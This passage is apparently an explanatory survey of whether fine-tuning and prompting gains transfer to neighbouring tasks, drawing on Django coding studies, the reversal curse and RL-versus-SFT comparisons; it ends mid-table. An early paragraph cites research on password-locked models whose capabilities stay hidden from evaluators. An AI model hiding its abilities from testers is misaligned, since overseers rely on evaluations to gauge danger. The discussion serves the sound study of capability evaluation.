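# Whether gains from fine-tuning and prompting transfer to neighbouring tasks

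## What it means for a gain to transfer

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text, then improve it on particular tasks by training it further or by changing the instructions and software around it. Transfer is the effect of that later work on tasks it did not target. For example, a model that gets better at fixing bugs in one program may also get better at fixing bugs in a different program, or at finding errors in a mathematical proof. Its performance on those other tasks may also stay the same or get worse. Researchers call a loss negative transfer, and they also call it forgetting if the model could do the task beforehand.

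The target task is the job that someone trained the model or wrote the prompt for. A neighbouring task is one outside the training that plausibly needs some of the same skills.

Transfer matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that simple prompting often misses what a model can do, and that major AI companies plan to train models on the tested task as part of their evaluations. If a tester trains a model on one hacking exercise and its score doubles, the tester can't tell from that score how much better the model has become at hacking in general.

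### Fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small, chosen set of data. The base model is the model before this training, even if it had already been fine-tuned, and a checkpoint is a saved version from afterwards. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which training continues on the new data with a learning rate often ten to a thousand times lower than before. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the network's weights.

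Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers, called demonstrations, and raises the probability that the model would write them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a judge grades them, and training makes the high-graded ones more likely. Either method can adjust all the model's weights, or freeze them and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA).

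Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and a better one may contain clearer instructions, a few solved examples or a role to play. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working routine. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model builds a scaffold to raise another model's score on a hidden benchmark, with a random 2% sample of the benchmark to practise on. Any gain there belongs to the model and scaffold together, and may disappear if the scaffold is removed.

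### Having an ability and showing it

Greenblatt and colleagues offer two informal definitions and say they know of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to exhibit the capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not effectively supply the ability. Their example is translating single French words into English. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable because the instruction contains no vocabulary, so any correct translation has to come from the model. A prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not reasonable, because the model only has to look the words up.

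A model can have a capability but fail to show it for trivial reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This also makes it very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has found might elicit it. If a developer or auditor does not know a prompt that works, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that party.

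Their definition covers only prompts, so a model does not count as having an ability that a little fine-tuning would bring out. That limits the definition's use here, but the dictionary test carries over fairly well to training data. Forty thousand French–English word pairs are a dictionary whether they are in a prompt or a training set, but ten pairs are not. If a model trains on ten pairs and then translates thousands of other words, the vocabulary was already in the base model. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a latent ability may take very little data to bring out, while an absent one requires more information because training has to write the missing structure into the weights. Before training, the two cases can look identical because the model fails in both.

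A description of a capability must also state the range of inputs it covers. Jain and colleagues use the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds numbers up to 255. Given 300 + 5, it drops the part of 300 that does not fit into eight bits and returns 49, which is well-formed but wrong. The circuit can add, but only 8-bit numbers. A language model may likewise recognise the sentiment of a passage in one language and fail in another. Similarly, we cannot say whether a model can debug code without specifying which code.

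### Elicitation and capability creation

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Capability creation means training a model to produce what the base model could not practically produce. The qualifier "practically" is needed because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, including correct proofs. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can produce under a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable and as creation if it changes the set. On their account, neither SFT nor RL is always elicitation or always creation. The demonstrations used in SFT can contain solutions that the base model would never have found, and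 RL can merely reinforce answers that the base model already gives occasionally.

Researchers usually tell the two apart with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. In an invented test of 100 problems, suppose the base model solves each of 20 problems in 90% of attempts, each of another 50 in 5% of attempts, and the last 30 never. Its expected score on one attempt, Pass@1, is 20.5%. With 100 attempts per problem, it solves nearly all of the first 70, because the chance of failing a 5% problem every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Pass@100 is therefore about 70%.

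Now fine-tuning raises the success rate on the middle 50 problems from 5% to 80%. Pass@1 nearly triples, to 58%, but Pass@100 stays at about 70%, so the gain is elicitation. If Pass@100 had risen to 85% because the model had started to solve 15 of the hopeless problems, the natural interpretation would be creation.

Pass@N has its own weaknesses. A model that guesses randomly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so a high Pass@10 on a multiple-choice test is almost no evidence of ability. Whether a model "never" solves a problem also depends on the number of attempts. A problem that it solves once in ten thousand attempts will usually go unsolved at N = 100 but be solved at N = 100,000.

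A very large gain can still be pure elicitation. Li and Liu work this out for a common kind of RL that penalises the model for drifting away from the base model. At the optimum of that training, the odds between two answers *a* and *b* are

q(a) / q(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

Here p₀ is an answer's probability before training, q is its probability after, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer starts at 1% and gets a reward of 1, every wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.2. The exponential for the right answer is then e⁵, about 148, and its probability rises to about 60%. The model's benchmark score would rise sharply, even though it could already have given the same answers before training.

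A gain transfers if it also improves performance on neighbouring tasks. This is a separate question from whether the gain was elicited or created, since an elicited ability can be broad or narrow.

### What a higher score can reflect

A gain may come only from the model learning to put its answers in the required form. Many tests accept only a single letter, a number in a box, or code that runs unedited, so a model can work out the right content and still score zero because of a format failure. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show that learning the format produces a short early effect in training, distinct from acquiring a capability. If better formatting explains a gain, the gain should appear on every task with the same answer format, however remote the subject, and disappear once the grader accepts answers in any form.

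A gain can also come from a skill that fits the target task and little else. For example, Jain and colleagues start with a model that can count how often one symbol occurs in a string, and fine-tune it to count a second symbol. In the fine-tuning data, the second symbol always outnumbers the first by the same amount. The model can therefore get every training example right by counting the old symbol and adding a constant, but this method fails when the difference between the two counts changes. Jain and colleagues call such a thin layer over an old ability a "wrapper". A skill of this kind should raise scores on new examples drawn the same way as the training data, with little or no gain on other examples.

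The third possibility is that an underlying capability, meaning an ability that several tasks need, has become stronger. No single test measures such a capability, so evaluators have to infer it from performance across tasks. If it has become stronger, performance should improve on the tasks that need it, including those with a different subject and answer format.

An invented example shows how to distinguish these. A developer wants a model to fix bugs in program A and submit each fix as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines in a strict format. The developer fine-tunes three copies of the base model, each on different data, and gives all of them the same four tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

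| Trained on | New bugs in A, as patches | Bugs in B, as patches | Bugs in B, explained in words | Errors in written proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | 20 | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Trivial edits, as patches | 34 | 34 | 35 | 40 |
| Bugs in A, as patches | 55 | 34 | 36 | 40 |
| Bugs in many programs (A included, B not), as patches | 52 | 50 | 49 | 47 |

The base model finds 35% of the bugs in program B when it can explain them in words but correctly patches only 20%, so much of its trouble is with the patch format. Training on trivial edits, such as renaming a variable, raises the patch score on B by 14 points, though the training data contains no bugs. Training on program A's bugs raises the score on A by 35 points but the patch score on B by only the same 14. The other 21 points are specific to A and may come from learning where its files are and which mistakes its programmers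 tend to make. Only training on many programs helps when the model explains B's bugs in words, where skill at writing patches is no use, as we would expect if that training made the model better at locating faults.

The first column alone is misleading because the copy with the best score on A is not the copy that got better at debugging. The popular shortcut of dividing the gain on the neighbouring task by the gain on the target task is also misleading. For the copy trained on A's bugs, it gives 14/35, or 40% transfer to B, but the entire gain on B comes from formatting.

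The seven-point gain on proofs could be luck, because with 200 proofs in the test, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even a real gain could come from a habit such as checking each line twice. Psychologists face the same problem when they study training in people. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* notes that improvement on a task similar to the practised one could come from a strategy learned in training or from a better underlying skill.

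### How far gains might reach

People who say that fine-tuning "generalises", or that it doesn't, may have any of three claims in mind.

The narrowest claim is that gains occur only on the target task. One well-controlled gain on another task refutes this as a universal rule, so its defenders usually mean that most of the gain is limited to the target task. In the example, the copy trained on A's bugs fits this claim once formatting is accounted for.

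A middle claim is that gains spread as far as tasks share components, which would make partial transfer the normal case. A component could be an answer format, a body of facts or a solution method. On this view, a model that learned to write patches will do better on any test that requires patches, and one that learned to trace a value backwards through a program will do better wherever that method works.

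The broadest claim is that fine-tuning or prompting improves a general ability, something like reasoning or careful attention, and so improves performance even on tasks that have nothing obvious in common with the original task. This claim is the most useful if true, but also the easiest to refute, because it predicts improvement on so many tasks.

The study of transfer is older than computing. *Rethinking transfer a simple proposal with multiple implications* recounts that educators once assumed Latin and other taxing subjects improved people's "general skills of learning and attention". Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this sort of belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and took tests before and after with other letter pairs, misspelled words and scattered capital As. The practice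 carried over only in part. Accuracy improved most on *s*–*p* and *e*–*r*, pairs that share a letter with the training, which Thorndike and Woodworth attributed to such "identical elements". Later researchers distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the examples of algebra helping with geometry (near) and algebra helping with Chinese (far). Pooling 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, they report that cognitive training does produce near transfer, but that far transfer is zero after correction for placebo effects and publication bias. These results come from people doing memory drills, video games and music lessons, so we can't infer from them what a neural network will do, but the same experimental design can be applied directly to one.

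### What counts as a neighbour

Psychologists also don't always agree on which transfer is near and which is far. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of psychological research on transfer, attributes the lack of progress on far transfer to researchers' failure to specify the dimensions along which transfer can occur. Its own framework has nine. Gobet and Sala think near and far transfer are fairly easy to tell apart in most cases, but some cases are ambiguous, such as a gain on a broad test of working memory after practice on one working-memory exercise. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* counts this as far transfer, though its author knows of no official method for deciding. Gobet and Sala mention a graded scale on which different tasks that still target memory are "less near", so the same result could be reported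 as either near or far transfer.

"Neighbouring" is just as loose a word for language models unless the measure of distance is stated. Two tasks may share an answer format, a solution method, or a code base, in which case facts about its files help with both. These measures can disagree. If a model is trained to patch bugs in program A, explaining one of A's bugs in words is close to the training by code base but further away by format, while patching a bug in program B is close by format but further away by code base. The claim that a gain reached a neighbouring task is therefore vague unless the writer specifies which of these the tasks had in common.

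An experimenter also has to choose the measure of shared components before seeing where the gain went. One who looks for shared components afterwards will nearly always find some, and the middle claim then can't be proved wrong. Thorndike and Woodworth came close to doing this. They found that speed was more likely to improve than accuracy, and suggested that the practice had formed habits of eye movement which the other tasks also used. That may well be right, but they had measured time and errors, not eye movements.

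## Supervised fine-tuning on one task, tested on others

Programming is convenient for studying transfer because one large program can supply many different tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, used Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. They tested whether seven public checkpoints, which their developers had fine-tuned to fix reported bugs, had also improved at other programming work.

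The developers aimed for high scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problem reports from 12 Python projects. A model receives a project's code and one report, explores the code through a scaffold, and submits a patch that must pass the project's tests. Django accounts for 46% of the reports. A checkpoint that has improved at working inside large programs, or has only learned more about Django, should therefore do better on other Django tasks.

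Shibaev and colleagues built three such tasks from an April 2022 version of Django. In method generation, a model gets a file from which one method (a named block of code that does one job) is missing, and writes the method from a description. In method completion, it gets the first half of a method, with no added description, and writes the rest. In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error messages from Django's own tests, and has to find and rewrite the method. Each task has 359 items, and an answer is correct if it passes the Django tests that depend on the method. As a more distant neighbour, they added 341 self-contained programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Every model had one attempt at each item, without a scaffold.

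### Gains on the target, losses nearby

All seven checkpoints had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, according to their developers. On the four neighbouring tests, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, is a fairly typical case. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the small mismatches come from rounding.

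| | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 25.2 |
| Change | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |

Repair is the neighbour that most resembles fixing reported bugs, and it shows the largest loss.

Only one checkpoint, DeepSWE-Preview, has more gains than losses (+0.3, +0.8, +4.5 and −0.9). Its developers say they trained it with reinforcement learning. It also starts from a different base model, Qwen3-32B, so either the training method or the base model could explain its better results. Among the other checkpoints, 17 of 24 scores fell.

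The public checkpoints differ in their training data and methods, so Shibaev and colleagues also ran a tidier experiment of their own. They prepared 3,180 training examples for each Django task, kept related pieces of code on the same side of the split between training and test, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder at two sizes on one task at a time. These are the changes from the base model, in percentage points:

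| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | +7.0 | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | +14.5 | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | +8.9 | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | +5.3 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | +13.1 | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | +23.1 | −0.3 |

All six models improved on their own task. Of the 18 other scores, 13 fell.

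### Noise, format and the missing scaffold

A score of 60% on 359 items has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so many of these changes are too small to interpret individually. Two models that answer the same items can be compared more precisely, because only the items on which they differ matter. On method generation, the base model behind SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 230 items. The fine-tuned model lost 17 of those and gained 26 new ones. A net gain of 9 from 43 changed outcomes could easily be chance, because its standard error is the square root of 43, or about 6.6. The fine-tuned model's net loss of 26 items on repair is harder to explain by chance, because it would fall within two standard errors only if around 170 of the 359 outcomes had changed.

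The counts of rises and falls are weaker evidence than they look. If every score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 10 would turn up nearly one time in five. The comparisons aren't independent, either. Four of the seven checkpoints share a base model, so if that model happened to do unusually well on the repair items, all four would appear to have lost ground. (Shibaev and colleagues write that five of the seven checkpoints fell on most of the tests, but by the scores in their own table it is four.)

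Some of the biggest losses also have little to do with programming. SWE-agent-LM-7B dropped from 53% to 6% on method generation. In 113 cases, a correct answer was replaced by one the grader could not run because the model had wrapped its code in tags meant for an agent scaffold. Another 54 answers had faulty indentation. This checkpoint accounts for over 60% of the seven checkpoints' combined net loss on the Django tasks. Across all seven, Shibaev and colleagues attribute 47% of the newly wrong answers to format or parsing problems and 53% to mistakes in the code itself. The split is approximate because they count syntax errors as mistakes in the code, although stray text in an answer can also cause them.

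Testing without a scaffold put the checkpoints at a disadvantage, because they had learned to work inside one. To check how much this mattered, Shibaev and colleagues put the two SWE-agent models and their base models into the SWE-agent scaffold and asked for the same methods, with a limit of ten steps. The 32B base model, which solves 64% of the items when given the file, solved 8.6% in the scaffold, and its fine-tuned version solved 39.6%. The 7B base model solved 0% and its fine-tuned version 24.5%.

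So the training improved results on a task outside it by 25 to 31 points, provided the scaffold stayed the same. Shibaev and colleagues still count this as a failure of transfer, because every model scored lower with the scaffold than without it, except the 7B checkpoint that had trouble with the plain format. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, about what it and its base model score without a scaffold. They did not test the base model with 75 steps, so we don't know whether it would have caught up. Most likely, the checkpoints had become much better at operating the scaffold but hardly any better at writing methods. That would fit the view that gains transfer to the extent that tasks share components.

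It also casts some doubt on the target score. The base model can write 64% of the methods but gets only 8.6% through the scaffold, so it is bad at using the scaffold. The same problem may partly explain its 7% on SWE-bench Verified, in which case part of the 33-point gain came from learning to use the scaffold.

The result is also limited to models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Bigger models might lose even less, since the larger SWE-agent model kept to the plain answer format and the smaller one did not. The models' pre-training data also probably included Django's 2022 code. If the base models were partly reproducing it from memory, training on bug fixing would have had less room to improve their results.

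Even allowing for these objections, the improvement is unlikely to have been very broad. SWE-agent-LM-32B is unlikely to have truly gained more than about six points on method generation. In the controlled experiment, the damage from completion training is at least partly due to format, since a model that has learned to write the second half of a method will fail when asked for a whole one. The four models other than those two gained an average of 11 points on the task each was trained on and lost an average of 1.3 on the others. These results show little sign that general coding ability improved and no good evidence that it declined.

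### Tests that gain from almost any training

Whether a score rose depended heavily on the test. Across the public checkpoints and the six controlled models, scores on method generation rose in 9 of the 11 cases where that was a neighbouring task, compared with 6 of 35 cases for the other three tests.

*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across many more combinations of training and test data. The study used four multiple-choice benchmarks in the same 11 languages: ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (how everyday situations continue), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU (academic subjects). The researchers fine-tuned nine models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on one benchmark in one language at a time, with at most 300 examples, then tested each fine-tuned model on every other combination of benchmark and language.

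Scores rose by an average of 1.25 points on the same benchmark in a different language, 0.81 points on a different benchmark in the same language, and 0.78 points on a different benchmark in a different language. The median cross-task change was smaller, a rise of 0.17 points. About 57% of cross-task scores rose, and around one in ten fell by a point or more.

Global-MMLU accounted for 86% of the gain, so this result compares less favourably with the Django result than it first appears to. Within a language, training on each of the other three benchmarks raised Global-MMLU scores by between 2.6 and 3.1 points. The average change across the remaining nine pairs of benchmarks was only 0.15 points.

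Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that Global-MMLU scores rise because the models use knowledge and reasoning patterns learned on the other tasks. That's hard to accept as it stands, because three hundred examples are unlikely to have taught the models much about academic subjects. Training on Global-MMLU itself in another language raised the score by only 0.69 points, and it should have helped more if the models were getting better at academic questions. Answer format doesn't explain the gains well either. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag trained the models to reply with a letter, as Global-MMLU requires, but TruthfulQA trained them to write the answer out and helped almost as much. The cause remains unclear, so these gains are poor evidence for a stronger underlying capability.

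The amount of training may explain why the grid shows so little harm. Dymkiewicz and colleagues report that training in another language recovers about 62% of the gain from training directly on the target, which puts the direct gain at only about two points. In a smaller experiment, they varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complex a change it can make to the weights. Raising the rank from 8 to 128 increased the average gain from 0.5 to 0.9 points, but it also increased the share of scores that fell by at least a point from 4% to 19%. Shibaev and colleagues used rank 128 and over ten times as many examples, but a lower learning rate, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

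In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) report a sharper boundary between trained and untrained tasks. They fine-tuned models to pick from a list of options and give a probability for each, as a company might do to route customer messages to the right department. Every version of their training data included routing tasks. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 5 to 8 points and their 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 37 to 42. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge unlike anything in the training data, neither model's score changed by more than a point in the three training runs in their main comparison.

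The training method penalised departures from the base model's behaviour outside the choice itself, which could have suppressed useful transfer as well as damage. But weakening or removing the penalty barely changed the benchmark scores, so it is probably not why the gains did not transfer to other tasks. Removing it did affect format, with the larger model adding unwanted text after its answer on 69 of 231 questions.

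### Facts that work in only one direction

Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts, and recalling a fact in reverse is a task very close to recalling it in the order it was taught. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on statements about celebrities they had invented, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The training data had 30 facts of this kind, each in 30 paraphrases, always with the description before the name.

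After fine-tuning on facts stated with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts taught with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse. Exact-match scoring could miss partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. After training with the name first, the description made the correct name no more likely than a random name from the training set. Different model sizes, a much larger dataset, more paraphrases, and extra facts stated in both orders did not help.

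The models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented information, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt, then asked questions that required the model to reverse or combine it. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents.

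On the fictional celebrities from the earlier experiment, the model scored nearly perfectly with the information in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning. Random guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it favoured names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as any failure to link the description to the name.

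The gap was narrower in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as one being more dangerous than another, and tested the reverse of each. Prompting still beat fine-tuning. With simple syllogisms (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C), fine-tuning scored above chance, but prompting did much better.

Lampinen and colleagues built their richest dataset by replacing the words in a real network of 110 kinds of animals and objects with nonsense words, so a model might learn that "gruds" are a type of "abmes" without knowing that these stand for dogs and mammals. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals on this dataset. They suggest that other facts helped. A model that learns that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has a second way to get from eagles to birds, even if only by association. Neither method did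 well on categories that had only one fact in the training data.

The reversal curse also depends on how a model learns to predict text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama, which predicts each word from the words before it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping chosen strings such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models with standard training. One-way learning is therefore a common result of ordinary fine-tuning on isolated facts rather than a law about neural networks.

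Lampinen and colleagues proposed a remedy that still uses ordinary fine-tuning. They asked a model to read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then came close to prompting on the celebrity test and outperformed it on many others. But the training data now includes the reversed statements, so this method trains the model on the neighbouring tasks and doesn't show that gains transfer to them.

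These experiments mostly concern facts, whereas debugging is a skill. Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with an invented procedure for transforming formulas, similar to the rules for derivatives in calculus. The models saw some combinations of rules and had to apply other combinations. Examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. The problem may therefore extend to procedures, but one toy procedure is weak evidence about a skill as broad as programming.

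### Training on many tasks at once

When all the training examples come from one task, a model can improve by learning habits that fail on other tasks. The Django models trained on completion could succeed by always writing a fragment. If half the examples had asked for whole methods, that habit would have failed half the time, and the model would have had to use the instructions to decide what to write. Each additional task can rule out another such habit, so what the model does learn is more likely to help on tasks outside the training data.

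In the classic case, Google fine-tuned FLAN (2021) on many language tasks phrased as instructions and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues cite that work as evidence that training on many tasks can improve performance on unseen ones. But they also cite Mueller and colleagues (2024), who found in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning* that such training can reduce later transfer to unseen tasks. Adding tasks evidently isn't enough, and the choice of tasks must matter.

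Training on a mixture of tasks can show transfer only if the model is also tested on tasks outside the mixture. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) fine-tuned small models on multiple-choice questions from 16 topics together and reported gains of 6 to 27 points for five of the models. Most of those five already answered in the right format almost every time before fine-tuning, so the larger gains probably came from choosing the correct answer more often. But the 108 test questions came from the same 16 topics and the same templates as the training data, and the whole benchmark has only 158 distinct question stems.

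Li and Wagle's recent study is more useful because it compared narrower and broader training mixtures on tests outside the training data. The narrowest mixture contained only customer-message routing. They then added reasoning questions, then long documents. JevBench, in the last column below, is a set of 231 varied decisions that they kept out of training. The table shows changes in points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

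| Training data | Training steps | Banking77 | MMLU (academic subjects) | JevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 2,984 | +7.7 | −4.0 | −6.5 |
| Routing and reasoning | 938 | +4.9 | +0.8 | −4.3 |
| Routing, reasoning and long documents | 375 | +6.2 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

Training on routing alone made the model too likely to answer "yes", and its "yes" answers on JevBench rose from 36 to 49. The broader mixtures kept most of the gain on Banking77 and avoided most of the losses elsewhere. The first two mixtures had both caused a loss on JevBench's long questions, which adding long documents also reversed.

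Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the broadest mixture was also trained for an eighth as many steps as the narrowest, and less training usually does less damage. Li and Wagle chose what to add partly by studying errors on JevBench, so they treat the comparison as exploratory. The recovery on MMLU is somewhat better evidence that variety helps, since they did not describe choosing data to fix errors there, but the difference in steps affects it too.

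Even with the broadest mixture, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on JevBench than it had before fine-tuning, so variety reduced the loss but did not produce a general gain. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 3.0 points when trained on routing alone and gained 1.3 when trained on all three kinds of data, but that gain is only three questions out of 231.

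## Reinforcement learning in one domain, tested in others

The one Django checkpoint whose developers reported using RL had better results than the others, but it also had a different base model, so RL may not explain the difference. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, avoided this problem by training the same base model on the same mathematics problems, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning.

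### The same problems, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, and trained it on 47,000 problems with known answers. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, the base model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer. The RL algorithm, GRPO, makes a solution more likely if its reward was above the average for attempts at the same problem.

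The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The SFT column gives results after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations generated by Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
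| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
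| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised all 12 scores. SFT did almost as well on three of the mathematics tests but lowered seven of the 12 scores. Those seven include the last four tests, which Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning tasks. They also compared 15 other fine-tuned models with their base models. By their measure, all nine SFT models did worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models did better.

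Much of the SFT model's loss seems to come from answers in the wrong format. HaluEval questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% therefore can't just reflect poor judgement of facts, and the grader probably couldn't parse most of the model's answers. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B shows the same effect without any change to its weights. Turning on thinking mode lowers its score from 70.7% to 5.5% on HaluEval and from 44.1% to 2.6% on CoQA.

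Some of these failures would still annoy a user. One test prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The SFT model broke this instruction by first writing out its reasoning about what the user wanted, then kept returning to the same points for thousands of words. It could probably still write an email, but a pattern learned from the mathematics demonstrations interfered.

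The SFT and RL runs differed in learning rate as well as in whether they trained by imitation or reward. The SFT learning rate was 50 times higher, and a lower one might have done less damage.

### An index of transfer

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a Transferability Index. They take the relative gain on each benchmark, average it within each group, and divide by the average for mathematics:

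relative gain on a benchmark = (score after − score before) / score before

index for a group = 100 × (mean relative gain in the group) / (mean relative gain in mathematics)

The RL model's relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, a mean of 175.9%. Its gains on the non-reasoning tests are 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, a mean of 51.6%. Dividing the second mean by the first gives an index of 29.3%, which matches the paper's figure.

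The printed indices for other reasoning don't match the relative gains they are calculated from. The RL model's gains of 35%, 37%, 511% and 7% give an index of 83.9%, not 79.6%. The same calculation for the SFT model gives 85.7%, not 68.6%, which may be a copying slip because the model's ACPBench score is also 68.6. With the corrected figures, SFT is slightly ahead of RL on other reasoning.

Both figures depend almost entirely on ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% there, so a rise of 55 points counts as a relative gain of 511%, while the 15-point rise on GPQA-Diamond counts as only 35%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to 15.0% for RL and −0.5% for SFT. The non-reasoning index for RL similarly depends on CoQA, where the base model scored only 10.0%. Without CoQA, that index falls from 29.3% to 4.6%. None of these recalculated figures appears in the paper.

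Very low starting scores are also the most likely to come from format failures. The ACPBench questions in this experiment were multiple-choice, and random guessing would normally score above 10.7%. The index may therefore give the most weight to the benchmark where the gain is the weakest evidence about planning.

The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain can inflate it. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on demonstrations that Qwen3-32B wrote with thinking mode off. Of the models in their controlled experiment, this one improved the least in mathematics, by less than five points on average, but had the highest index for other reasoning, at 741.5%.

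RL still has an advantage when gains are measured in percentage points. On the three reasoning tests other than ACPBench, the RL model gained an average of 9.5 points and the thinking-mode SFT model gained 0.9. Programming accounts for most of the difference.

### The same experiment on a second base model

These results seemed to fit the claim in the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They had compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on arithmetic and navigation tasks with unfamiliar rules or images. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how far the claim holds. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, on the mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues, then tested each on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

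After RL, Qwen's scores rose on eight of the 14 and fell on six. Gemma's rose on four and fell on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on these eight benchmarks, with changes in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
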